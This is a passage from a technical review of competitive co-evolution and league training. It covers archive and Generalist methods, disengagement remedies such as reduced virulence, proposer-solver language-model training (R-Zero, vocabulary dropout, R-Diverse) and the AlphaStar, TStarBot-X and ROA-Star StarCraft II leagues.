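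*Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, by Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), compares three kinds of archive with a method that has none. Simulated predator robots chased prey robots around a square arena three metres wide for up to 1,000 steps. The prey's score was the fraction of the 1,000 steps it survived, and the predator's was the remainder, so a capture at step 400 gave the prey 0.4 and the predator 0.6. Prey could drive slightly faster, and the researchers had adjusted this difference to keep the two sides balanced.

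All four methods improved a robot's network in the same way. The program made 40 slightly altered copies, tested each against ten opponents and moved the network's parameters in the direction that the better copies suggested. The methods differed in where the opponents came from:

- *Archive* draws them at random from the champions of all past generations.
- *MaxSolve\** keeps at most 25,000 champions. When the archive is full, it deletes one whose average results against opponents from ten stages of training are never better than those of some other member.
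- *Archive\** evolves ten separate lineages on each side, which all add their champions to a shared archive. This makes the stored opponents more varied.
- *Generalist* has no archive. It keeps 80 robots on each side and uses some of them to train and the rest to check the result.

Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method ten times, with 75 billion simulation steps per run, enough for 75 million full-length chases. They then took the best predator and the best prey from the end of each run, and had all 40 predators chase all 40 prey. The averages were:

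| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| MaxSolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant for both predators and prey. Archive* was significantly better than Archive, so the variety of stored opponents mattered. MaxSolve* was not significantly better than Archive, which suggests that removing poor opponents helped little. Results varied widely between pairings, with standard deviations of around 0.4.

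All four methods made progress over the whole run, but only Generalist's robots improved at every stage, while the others sometimes got worse. Nolfi and Pagliuca also tested the final robots against opponents from ten earlier stages. If robots improve steadily, the older an opponent is, the easier it should be to beat. This held over all ten stages for Generalist, but only over the last four for Archive and MaxSolve*. Training against an archive of old opponents therefore reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

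### How the Generalist method filters changes

Generalist works in rounds of 20 generations. On each side, the program does the following:

1. It picks ten of the 80 robots at random and copies them.
2. It picks the ten opponents that do best against those robots.
3. It trains the copies against these ten opponents for 20 generations.
4. It tests the trained copies against all 80 opponents, including the 70 that they didn't train against.
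5. It replaces the worst of the 80 robots with copies that outperform them in this test.

Suppose all 80 robots average 0.40 against the 80 opponents. One copy improves to 0.70 against its ten training opponents but drops to 0.35 against the other 70. Its overall average falls to (10 × 0.70 + 70 × 0.35)/80 = 0.394, so the program discards it. An ordinary co-evolutionary algorithm that tested it only against the ten would have kept it. Machine-learning developers similarly use held-out data to detect models that have memorised their training examples.

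A round of training takes 10 × 40 × 10 × 20 = 80,000 chases per side. If every pair meets once, the check adds 9% to this, with 6,400 chases to rank all 80 robots and 800 to test the ten copies. The comparison between the four methods included these extra steps.

Simione and Nolfi had earlier tested what happens without the filter, in five runs of 150,000 generations each. With an earlier version of Generalist, predators kept improving against opponents from the final generation until about generation 80,000, and prey until about generation 120,000. In a control group where every robot trained against every opponent, later robots were no better than their ancestors. A simplified version of Generalist, which kept the filter but didn't try to choose varied opponents, also produced lasting progress, though its robots were somewhat weaker. The filter therefore seems to matter more than the choice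 of opponents. The control group isn't a perfect test of this, because all 80 robots on a side evolved at once instead of ten at a time.

That difference may also help explain how Generalist avoids forgetting without an archive. At most ten of the 80 robots change in a round, and a robot stays as long as it does well. An old strategy that still works can therefore remain in the population and keep testing the other side, while one that every opponent can beat drops out. Miconi and Channon based their own algorithm on a similar idea. It removes an individual only after N defeats, so the population serves as an archive that discards outdated members. An ordinary hall of fame keeps every champion, so its robots spend more and more of their training on opponents from which they may no longer learn anything.

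The 2025 experiment covers one simulated task, and Nolfi and Pagliuca say that others should check whether the result holds elsewhere. Every group had an archive or a filter, so the experiment can't show how much the plain archive helped. The learning method used in all four groups may also have reduced forgetting, because each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

Even the best robots had specific weaknesses. Two of the ten Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods. But another, which was effective against most prey, spun harmlessly in place when one prey moved back and forth in front of it. A different predator kept making the same avoidable attack on a prey that circled it counterclockwise.

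## Disengagement: when one side always wins

Contests show which agents are better only if the agents get different results. *Disengagement* is the loss of the learning signal when one side wins nearly every contest. Cartlidge's *Rules of Engagement* (2004) compares it to a school exam on which so many students get top marks that universities can't pick out the best.

Suppose ten predators each chase ten prey, and every chase fails. All the predators score 0, including one that nearly caught something, so selection picks parents at random and harmful mutations spread as easily as useful ones. The prey all score 10, so they drift too. Forgetting affects only the skills that opponents don't test, but any skill can be lost during disengagement because opponents test none of them.

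Ordinary selection can cause disengagement by itself. Suppose 100 puzzles compete against 20 solvers and score a point for each solver they defeat. Ninety-five puzzles defeat all 20 solvers, and five defeat only 18. Those five are the only puzzles that show which solvers are better, but they have the lowest scores, so selection removes them first.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's average, so if all the answers to a question are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero. With groups of eight, this happens 0.8% of the time if the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, 43% of the time if its chance is 90%, and 92% of the time if it is 99%. The model learns nothing from these groups, though it doesn't mutate at random as an evolving population does. Many versions of GRPO penalise a model for moving away from a reference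 model, and in these groups only that penalty has any effect.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Co-evolving tests can solve half of this problem. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved *sorting networks*, which sort a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each comparison takes the numbers at two positions in the list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The best human design, from 1969, used 60.

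Hillis first scored a population of 65,536 sorting networks on random samples of test lists. After a few generations, nearly all the networks could sort most of the lists, so the scores did little to separate better networks from worse ones. The best network needed 65 comparisons.

Hillis then evolved the tests as well. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a set of 10 to 20 test lists. It scored a point for every list that its opposing network failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied, which kept the networks from settling permanently on one imperfect design. The best network now needed 61 comparisons. Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but does not report how much they varied.

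A reward for defeating networks keeps the tests from becoming too easy, but it can also make them too hard. At first, finding a list that a network can't sort is much easier than building a network that sorts every list. This was probably less of a problem for Hillis's networks because they all began with 32 comparisons, taken from known designs, that already sort most lists.

### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

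Cartlidge and Bullock introduced a remedy called *reduced virulence* in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002). It borrows from biology, where a parasite that kills its hosts too quickly has little time to spread. The method gives the highest fitness to parasites that win often but not always. If x is a parasite's number of wins divided by the number achieved by the best parasite of its generation, its fitness is

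f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

This curve peaks at x = λ. Cartlidge mostly used three values of λ:

| Wins, relative to the best parasite | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

In these experiments, small groups of individuals were compared and the fittest always reproduced, so only the order of fitness values mattered. With λ = 1, individuals rank in the same order as they would by number of wins. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins four contests out of five ranks above one that wins all five. With λ = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which has the same shape as the weighting that some versions of prioritized fictitious self-play use to favor even matches.

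Cartlidge tested the method in the *numbers game*. Each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. The best strategy is all ones, so if players don't approach it, the training process is at fault. Two populations of 25, hosts and parasites, started with only zeros, and each player met five random opponents per generation. To give the parasites an advantage, Cartlidge made their mutations produce a one 75% or 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the hosts.

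In a typical run at the 90% setting, ordinary fitness led to disengagement within 50 generations, and the two sides never re-engaged. Disengaged hosts drifted towards 50 ones, the level that random mutation alone produces. Hosts that faced randomly generated opponents instead of co-evolving ones did better, reaching about 60 ones. Most of those opponents were far too strong or too weak, but a few were close enough to the hosts' level to separate the better hosts from the worse. With λ = 0.75, the populations stayed engaged throughout at both settings. At the 75% setting, the hosts reached about 90 ones.

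The remedy has to be in place before disengagement begins. Cartlidge started some runs with hosts so weak that they lost every contest, and λ had no effect on how long the populations took to re-engage. When every parasite wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them, so they have equal fitness whatever λ is. The populations must drift until a host avoids defeat by chance. With a lower λ, the parasite that failed to beat that host then has the most offspring, which keeps the contest close. Ordinary fitness tends to eliminate that parasite, and the populations disengage again.

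### Variety is not enough

Disengaged individuals all get the same score, and making them more varied may not change this, because a varied population can still lose every contest. Cartlidge used a *coin-toss game* to compare reduced virulence with fitness sharing, which rewards individuals for beating opponents that few others beat.

Each player in this game is a string of 100 letters, either H or T. The parasite tosses a coin that is more likely to land heads the more Hs the parasite has. After heads, the host wins if it has an H in at least 30 of the positions where the parasite has one. After tails, it needs 30 matching Ts. A host made up entirely of Hs can do well after heads but always loses after tails. The most useful host can win after either result. Cartlidge ran the game with and without each method, and typical runs went as follows:

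| | Without fitness sharing | With fitness sharing |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | Hosts switched back and forth between Hs and Ts, with occasional disengagement | Half the hosts specialised in Hs and half in Ts |
| λ = 0.5 | Hosts learned to win after either result | Hosts split into two groups of specialists, then learned to win after either result |

Fitness sharing on its own stopped the switching, but every host still lost after one of the two results. The population as a whole won about half its contests, so the weakness didn't show in its win rate.

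Sorting networks provided a harder test. Cartlidge evolved networks of 45 comparisons to sort 13 numbers, with populations of 25 to 225 and 30 runs for each condition. Each network faced a parasite made of 40 lists. Cartlidge measured success by the share of all possible inputs that the best network could sort. Both λ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5 produced significantly better networks than ordinary fitness, especially in small populations. Ordinary co-evolution was no better than random test lists until the population reached 100.

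This pattern fits the explanation that reduced virulence helps by preventing disengagement, which is less likely in larger populations. When each network met only nearby parasites on a grid, as in Hillis's experiment, reduced virulence helped at every population size. Cartlidge suggests that parasites on a grid repeatedly meet related networks and adapt to their particular weaknesses.

### The phantom parasite and comparisons within a population

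Christopher Rosin's earlier remedy, the *phantom parasite*, removes the extra reward for beating every opponent. Any parasite that beats all its real opponents loses to an imaginary one, which every other parasite beats. With five real opponents, winning four is therefore worth the same as winning all five. In the numbers game, this caused less disengagement than ordinary fitness, but more than reduced virulence with λ = 0.75 or 0.5 when the parasites had a large advantage. It also did worse than reduced virulence on sorting networks. The phantom gives a parasite that wins four contests no advantage over one that wins five, so selection does little to preserve beatable parasites.

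Ficici and Pollack proposed adding a third population, so that a parasite is rewarded for being easy for a "friendly" population of hosts and hard for a "hostile" one. A parasite that defeats every host therefore scores lower than one that some hosts can beat. Cartlidge considers this method complicated because it needs an extra population and parasites that can be easy for one host population and hard for the other.

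The scoring can also be changed so that the losers' results differ from one another. In Miconi and Channon's N-strikes-out algorithm, an individual drops out after N defeats. When Miconi and Channon simply matched members of two populations against each other, one side soon won every contest, so every member of the other side collected defeats at the same rate, however well it had played.

One solution to disengagement is to count defeats between members of the same population. Two creatures from that population take turns competing against the same opponent for control of a box, and scores depend on how close each creature ends up to the box. If both lose but one finishes much closer than the other, the closer one gets a win and the other gets a defeat. The algorithm reuses one of the two results in the next comparison, so each comparison usually needs only one new contest.

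Miconi and Channon's algorithm compares members of one population by their scores against a common opponent. This eliminated disengagement in their experiments, but it requires scores that distinguish a narrow loss from a heavy one. Two chess players who both get checkmated would still tie. The algorithm also wasn't consistently better than its main rival, by Karl Sims, which tests each population against the other's current champion. It won clearly at first, then lost to a version of Sims's algorithm with harsher selection, and eventually matched it after further changes. Sims's algorithm also compares members of one population against a common opponent, so these results don't measure how much such comparisons help.

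### R-Zero's half-right questions

In proposer-solver training, the proposer has the same role as Hillis's parasites. If it writes only questions that the solver always or never gets right, the solver has nothing to learn from. R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) therefore rewards the proposer for questions that the solver gets right about half the time.

The proposer and solver start as copies of the same language model and take turns training. R-Zero has no answer key, so it uses the solver's agreement with itself as a substitute for correctness:

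1. The proposer writes a mathematics question.
2. The solver answers it several times, for instance ten.
3. The program finds the share s of answers that agree with the most common one.
4. The proposer receives the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch.
5. Once the proposer has trained, it writes a large set of new questions. The solver trains on those of middling difficulty, with its own most common answer as the correct one.

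The proposer's reward is 0.5 if five of the solver's ten answers agree, 0.1 if nine agree, and zero if all ten agree. The solver's answers can also agree but be wrong, which is a separate problem from disengagement.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that this reward doesn't keep the questions at the right level. With two sizes of Qwen3 model, they ran five rounds of a modified version of R-Zero in which the solver trained on the proposer's stated answers. The solver trained only on questions with an s between 0.3 and 0.7. Between the first and second rounds, most new questions became too easy, and their average s rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the 8-billion one. By the fifth round, only 11.8% of questions with the smaller model and 6.4% with the larger one fell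 within the range.

The proposer had also settled on a few question templates. R-Zero penalizes repetition by comparing wording, but measures based on wording barely changed as the questions became more alike in meaning. Dineen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of rules in language. A chess player has to follow the rules of chess to create a difficult position, but a proposer can confuse the solver with phrasing that doesn't make the mathematics any harder.

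### Blocking words and remembering old questions

Their remedy, *vocabulary dropout*, blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary, redrawn for every batch of questions. The proposer writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, so if the token that begins a phrase it often uses is blocked, it has to write something else. Tokens needed for the question's format are exempt. The table gives the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after five rounds.

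| Model | Untrained | No blocking | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

Blocking 25% of tokens helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one. More than four-fifths of the larger model's 4.4-point gain came from three short competition tests, where a few questions can change the score considerably.

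More questions in the right range did not always produce a better solver. Blocking 25% of tokens raised the share of questions in that range from 6.4% to 17.6% for the larger model and from 11.8% to 15.3% for the smaller one, but the smaller model's solver got worse. A better guide to whether the solver improves is the number of questions in that range for which the proposer's answer is correct. When GPT-4.1-mini was used to check the answers, this number rose from 163 to 325 for the larger model but fell from 275 to 269 for the smaller one. In one question, someone with 50 dollars buys an ice cream for 10 dollars, and the proposer's answer was that 50 dollars remain. All ten of the solver's attempts gave the correct answer, 40, and the program marked them wrong.

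To check whether the questions themselves had improved, Dineen and colleagues kept only those whose answers a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, confirmed. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the vocabulary-dropout questions averaged 41.3 on seven tests, and the one trained on the ordinary questions averaged 38.2. So vocabulary dropout produced better questions, although more than 80% of what the larger proposer wrote was still too easy or too hard.

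In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's proposer also returns to questions from earlier rounds. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to old ones rose from 71% to 84% during training. This resembles strategy cycling. R-Zero's penalty can't detect it because the penalty compares each question only with others in the current batch. Repetition can also harm training without disengagement. A solver might get each question right half the time, which gives a strong learning signal, but still practise only a few skills.

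R-Diverse stores questions from all earlier rounds and lowers the proposer's reward for writing similar ones. A second model translates each question into a short computer program, and R-Diverse compares the programs instead of the wording. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels can produce nearly the same program. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, which reduces forgetting.

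On seven mathematics tests, the 4-billion-parameter solver trained with R-Zero peaked at 49.1 after three rounds. By the fifth round it had fallen to 42.9, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. With R-Diverse, it kept improving and reached 52.6. The 8-billion-parameter solver fell from 54.7 to 53.1 with R-Zero but reached 56.5 with R-Diverse. Removing the stored questions lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. R-Diverse reduced the share of new questions that repeated old ones only from 59% to 53%.

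### Does moderation hold back the stronger side?

If a parasite gets its highest fitness by losing some contests, selection doesn't push it to become as strong as possible, and its opponents may then stop improving too. Cartlidge tested this by having a single population play the numbers game against itself, which kept the contest even. After 600 generations, players averaged 99.1 ones out of 100 with λ = 1, 94.8 with λ = 0.75 and 75.1 with λ = 0.5. The objection is correct when the two sides are well matched, but moderation can still help both when one has a large advantage. In the uneven numbers game, both parasites and hosts reached a higher level with λ = 0.75 than when the two sides disengaged.

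Cartlidge also tried adjusting λ during training. The program counted the distinct scores in the population, then raised λ when there were many and lowered it when there were few. In the even version of the numbers game, this brought the average back up to 99.2, and in the uneven version it prevented most disengagement. On sorting networks, it did no better than a fixed λ of 0.75 or 0.5.

When language models are trained with a 50% success target, the questions can get harder as the solver improves. Li and colleagues collected 200 questions from each round of R-Diverse and had GPT-4o supply the correct answers. In every round, the solver that the proposer was training against got between 47% and 51% right. The untrained model got 47.5% of the first round's questions right but only 39% of the fifth round's, so the questions had become harder. However, an average near 50% doesn't prove that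 each question was useful, because the solver would get the same average if it always answered half the questions correctly and never the other half, and it would learn nothing from either.

The proposers did not become much better at mathematics. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments without vocabulary dropout, the larger proposer's score went from 38.9 before training to 38.8 after, and the smaller one's rose from 30.1 to 32.8. This matters little if the developer only wants the solver. A developer who wants the stronger side, as when training a chess program, can keep rewarding wins and choose more evenly matched opponents.

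A more capable proposer may not help the solver much. When Dineen and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter proposer with a 4-billion-parameter solver, the solver averaged 38.8, only half a point more than with a proposer of its own size. Adding vocabulary dropout to this unequal pair lowered the score by 1.4 points.

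## League training in AlphaStar and later StarCraft systems

AlphaStar's league combines remedies for cycling, forgetting and disengagement. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings, while seeing only what is near their own units. Training needs all three remedies because the game has no single best plan. An early attack can beat a player who invests in a larger economy, good defences can stop the early attack, and the player with the larger economy eventually beats the defender. An agent also has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game, so it can't try everything.

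Every agent in the league gets the same rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues vary which opponents an agent meets, when the system stores a copy of the agent and when the agent has to start again. They relate the method to policy-space response oracles, but use hand-written rules instead of calculating an equilibrium.

### Three kinds of agent

The league has three kinds of agent, which all begin as copies of a network that has learned to imitate human players.

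*Main agents* are the ones the developers intend to use. Each plays 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The other 15% are against old main agents that it can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If no such opponents exist, it uses these games for self-play too.

*Main exploiters* train only to beat the main agents, so they don't need to be good all-round players. An attack that any prepared opponent could stop is still useful if the main agents aren't prepared for it.

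*League exploiters* train against frozen players of every kind. They search for strategies that no player in the league can beat, even if those strategies have obvious weaknesses.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the system stores a copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
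| When it restarts from the imitation network | Never | After every stored copy | After a stored copy, with a probability of 25% |

AlphaStar's hardware processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore had less than a day to find a weakness before it restarted. Restarting loses the skill an exploiter had learned but makes its attacks more varied, because an exploiter that kept its old network would probably refine its last attack instead of finding a different one.

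A restarted exploiter may lose almost every game to a main agent that has trained for weeks. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against earlier copies of the main agents, which are easier to beat.

Suppose an exploiter discovers an early attack that wins 80% of its games against the main agents. The system stores a copy and restarts the exploiter. The main agents keep playing against the stored copy until they learn to stop the attack, and they play against it more often again if they later lose that skill.

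### Choosing opponents by win rate

The league picks frozen opponents by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP). If learner A beats player B with probability x_B, the chance that A's next opponent is B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / (sum of f(x_C) over all candidates C)

The function f sets how much weight a player gets for each win rate. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead. For three frozen players that A beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the shares of games are:

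| Weighting | Player A beats 90% of the time | Player A beats 50% of the time | Player A beats 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (fictitious self-play) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The weighting (1 − x)² discourages forgetting and cycling. If an agent starts losing to an old strategy, it plays a larger share of its games against that strategy, so it can't succeed by beating only the newest opponents.

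This weighting also gives the agent more reason to learn defences against rare exploits. Suppose the league has 99 ordinary players that the agent beats 90% of the time and one exploiter that it beats 10% of the time. With equal weights, the exploiter appears in 1% of games. A defence that raises the win rate against the exploiter to 50%, but lowers it by one percentage point against everyone else, would reduce the agent's average from 89.2% to 88.6%, so an agent trained to maximise that average would not learn it. With weights of (1 − x)², the exploiter appears in 45% of games, and the defence clearly raises the weighted average.

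The weighting x(1 − x) helps prevent disengagement. Suppose a restarted exploiter wins 1% of its games against a recent copy of a main agent and 40% against an early copy. With (1 − x)², it would play 73% of its games against the recent copy and lose nearly all of them. With x(1 − x), it would play 96% of its games against the early copy. Reduced virulence also favours even contests, but it changes the stronger side's reward, whereas PFSP changes only which opponents an agent plays.

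Neither formula gives any weight to an opponent that the agent always beats. To detect whether an agent later forgot how to beat such an opponent, AlphaStar's developers ran extra evaluation games that updated the table of win rates even for pairs that no longer met in training.

### Removing one part at a time

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system with *ablations*, experiments that leave out one component to see how much worse the result is. They rated the agents in thousands of games against a fixed pool of test opponents. To compare whole leagues, they also used *relative population performance*, which is one league's expected result against another when players are drawn from each in Nash equilibrium proportions, with 50% meaning an even match.

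| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 Elo points. Vinyals and colleagues use e instead of the usual 10 in their Elo formula, so a 284-point lead means a 67% chance of winning, compared with 84% on the usual scale.

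Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents in a league without exploiters. It measured forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current agents only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
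| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play contributed most to the agents' strength in this comparison. An agent that trains only against frozen copies rarely faces an equally strong opponent, and both methods without self-play performed much worse. Adding PFSP to self-play raised the rating by only 21 points, which corresponds to a 51% chance of winning, but increased the lowest win rate from 46% to 71%.

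Choosing past players with equal probability protected the agent against forgetting almost as well as prioritising them with PFSP (69% versus 70%). But PFSP made the agent 130 points stronger, probably because the agent wasted fewer games on opponents it always beat.

All these experiments used one map and one match-up, Protoss (one of the game's three races) against Protoss. They stopped after 10^10 steps, about 5% of what each main agent received in the full run. If the system stored copies on its usual schedule, a main agent had only about five earlier versions of itself that it could have forgotten how to beat. Training against old opponents could help much more in a longer run.

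The gain from league exploiters may be somewhat inflated, because the test pool included 20 league exploiters from the full run, and agents that had trained against league exploiters were better prepared for them. Exploiters also use computing power. Nine of the twelve learning agents in the full run were exploiters, and the ablations don't show what the main agents could have achieved with that hardware.

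### The part played by human games

AlphaStar used human games in three ways. First, each agent learned to imitate moves from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Second, during reinforcement learning, agents were penalized for deviating from the imitation network's choices. Third, main agents sometimes received a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units, and earned extra reward for following it. The ablation added these one at a time, again without exploiters.

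| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent rated below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, at 418. Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of flying units. An agent that can fight only on the ground will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and win with them, so training discourages the agent from building them.

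The penalty alone added 380 points, more than both kinds of exploiter together. Part of that gain may have come from stopping the agent from cycling, as a pull towards a fixed reference policy does in DeepNash, rather than from helping it discover strategies. This experiment can't separate the two effects.

Human data made the largest difference to strength in the short experiments. Self-play and the exploiters mattered about equally. Adding self-play to PFSP gained 267 points, and adding both kinds of exploiter gained 284. The comparison is incomplete because no test combined exploiters with an agent trained without human games. Exploiters restart from the imitation network, so human data also determines which attacks they can find in a day of training.

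### The full run

DeepMind trained twelve agents for 44 days, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. Each agent played 16,000 games at a time, and the league grew to almost 900 players.

DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously in the game's official online ranking. The imitation network alone rated above 84% of human players. AlphaStar rated above 99.5% after 27 days of league training and above 99.8% after 44 days. In the final test, the Protoss agent won 25 of 30 games, and the Terran and Zerg agents each won 18 of 30. Reinforcement learning in a league clearly added a great deal to imitation, but DeepMind did not repeat the full run without exploiters, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the exploiters at this scale.

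The results within the league show little sign of cycling. Vinyals and colleagues calculated a Nash equilibrium over the players that existed at each point in training, and it put most of its weight on recent players. Cycling would have returned weight to older ones. They also counted cycles of three players in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. For Protoss against Protoss, they found about 3,000,000 such cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone.

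The league had 15,000 times as many cycles of three agents (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) that included an exploiter as cycles made up only of main agents. Exploiters' larger numbers explain only a small part of this difference. If they were about 70% of the players, there would be roughly 35 times as many possible groups of three with an exploiter as without one. The main agents could mostly be ranked by strength, while the exploiters kept producing specialised strategies that beat each other in cycles.

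The main agents also improved against 17 held-out strategies, which the developers had chosen by hand and trained without exploiters. The main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues interpret both trends as evidence that the main agents became more robust.

DeepMind acknowledges in the paper that these tests didn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play, where people could study it. Opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, and DeepMind stopped the test of the 27-day version early because players had begun to identify its account.

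### A league with less computation

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used 144 graphics processors at Tencent to try to reproduce AlphaStar's league in *TStarBot-X*. Their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. To make up for this, they trained only one race, Zerg, on one map and used a much smaller network.

Their copy of AlphaStar's league had one main agent and two exploiters of each kind. The main agent kept improving, but in several attempts it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, using either swarms of small Zerglings or sturdier Roaches. Agents across the league used few kinds of units.

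Han and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the exploiters' restarts. Training an exploiter for as many steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days after each restart. With fewer steps, restarted exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, especially as it improved. Their imitation network was also a weaker starting point than AlphaStar's, which had reached Diamond level in the official ranking. Theirs sometimes lost to players one level lower, in Platinum.

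They therefore added exploiters that start with an advantage:

- A *specific exploiter* starts from a network trained on human games with a particular unit or strategy, such as an early attack with workers. The team prepared six such networks.
- An *evolutionary exploiter* restarts from whichever earlier exploiter of its kind does best against the main agent. It gets stronger, but it may keep using the same strategy.
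- An *adaptive evolutionary exploiter* restarts from an earlier one that beats the current main agent in 20% to 50% of games. If two qualify, with win rates of 40% and 48%, it picks the one with 48%. If none qualifies, it returns to its original imitation network.

The adaptive rule prevents disengagement in much the same way as the x(1 − x) weighting, but it chooses the exploiter's starting point instead of its opponents. It also lets an exploiter keep working on an attack that nearly succeeds.

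In week-long comparisons, a league with the new exploiters used a much wider range of units than the copy of AlphaStar's league and produced clearly stronger main agents. The league as a whole was only slightly stronger than the copy. Each of its exploiters had half as much hardware as an exploiter in the copy, so their individual skill improved less.

Han and colleagues then achieved another large improvement by changing the learning rule. During the first four minutes of each game, they penalised agents whose policies moved too far from those of their own copies stored about 12 hours earlier. The stored copy improves along with the agent, so this penalty is less likely to hold the agent back than one that keeps it close to a weak imitation network. In the main 57-day run, all the agents became much stronger after the penalty was introduced on day 42. The team tested it only in a league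 that already had the new exploiters, so their results don't show how much it would have helped AlphaStar's original design.

The finished agent won 35 of 36 games against human players ranked Master or Grandmaster, though no opponent played it more than 13 times. It also had a wider view of the map than AlphaStar's final version. One Grandmaster who beat it once in five games said it was poor at handling several tasks at once.

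*TStarBot-X* also questions how well the exploiters worked in the original league. AlphaStar's published results show that main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agents late in training. Han and colleagues conclude that the hardware used to train these exploiters should have gone to something more useful, whereas Vinyals and colleagues interpreted the same trend as a sign that the main agents were robust. The results fit either weak exploiters or robust main agents, because a failed attack shows only that the exploiter found no weakness in the time it had.

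AlphaStar's games against humans give some support to the more critical explanation. Han and colleagues counted the units in those games and found that the Zerg agent built only four kinds in all its matches against other Zerg players. They suggest that variety is hard to maintain in this match-up and that training all three races together increases it somewhat.

### Giving each exploiter a strategy

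Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar in some of its published games by using uncommon strategies. One was the "cannon rush", in which a player builds defensive cannons beside the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar's developers give a cannon rush as an example of their held-out test strategies, so average improvement on those tests did not guarantee a reliable defence.

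Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, thought that exploiters failed late in training because they had to search the whole range of strategies for a weakness in an already strong agent. Their system, *ROA-Star*, gives most exploiters a particular strategy to work on, drawn from a set of 193 strategies found in human games. At each restart, an exploiter becomes one of three types:

- With a probability of 30%, it starts from the current main agent and practises one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often. It looks for weaknesses in how the main agent carries out familiar plans.
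- With a probability of 50%, it starts from the imitation network and practises a strategy that the main agent can't yet execute properly. It looks for plans that the main agent hasn't learned to face.
- With a probability of 20%, it gets no assigned strategy, as in AlphaStar.

AlphaStar rewarded agents for following a strategy by measuring how closely their builds matched a list of buildings and units overall. This was too imprecise for unusual strategies, because agents earned the reward by building the common items and skipping the critical ones. ROA-Star instead rewards exploiters practising unfamiliar strategies for each correct item up to their first mistake, and uses a second training signal to push them towards the item they missed. On six unusual strategies, exploiters trained this way built the last item correctly 50% to 80% of the time once they had completed all the earlier ones,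 while those trained with AlphaStar's reward never did.

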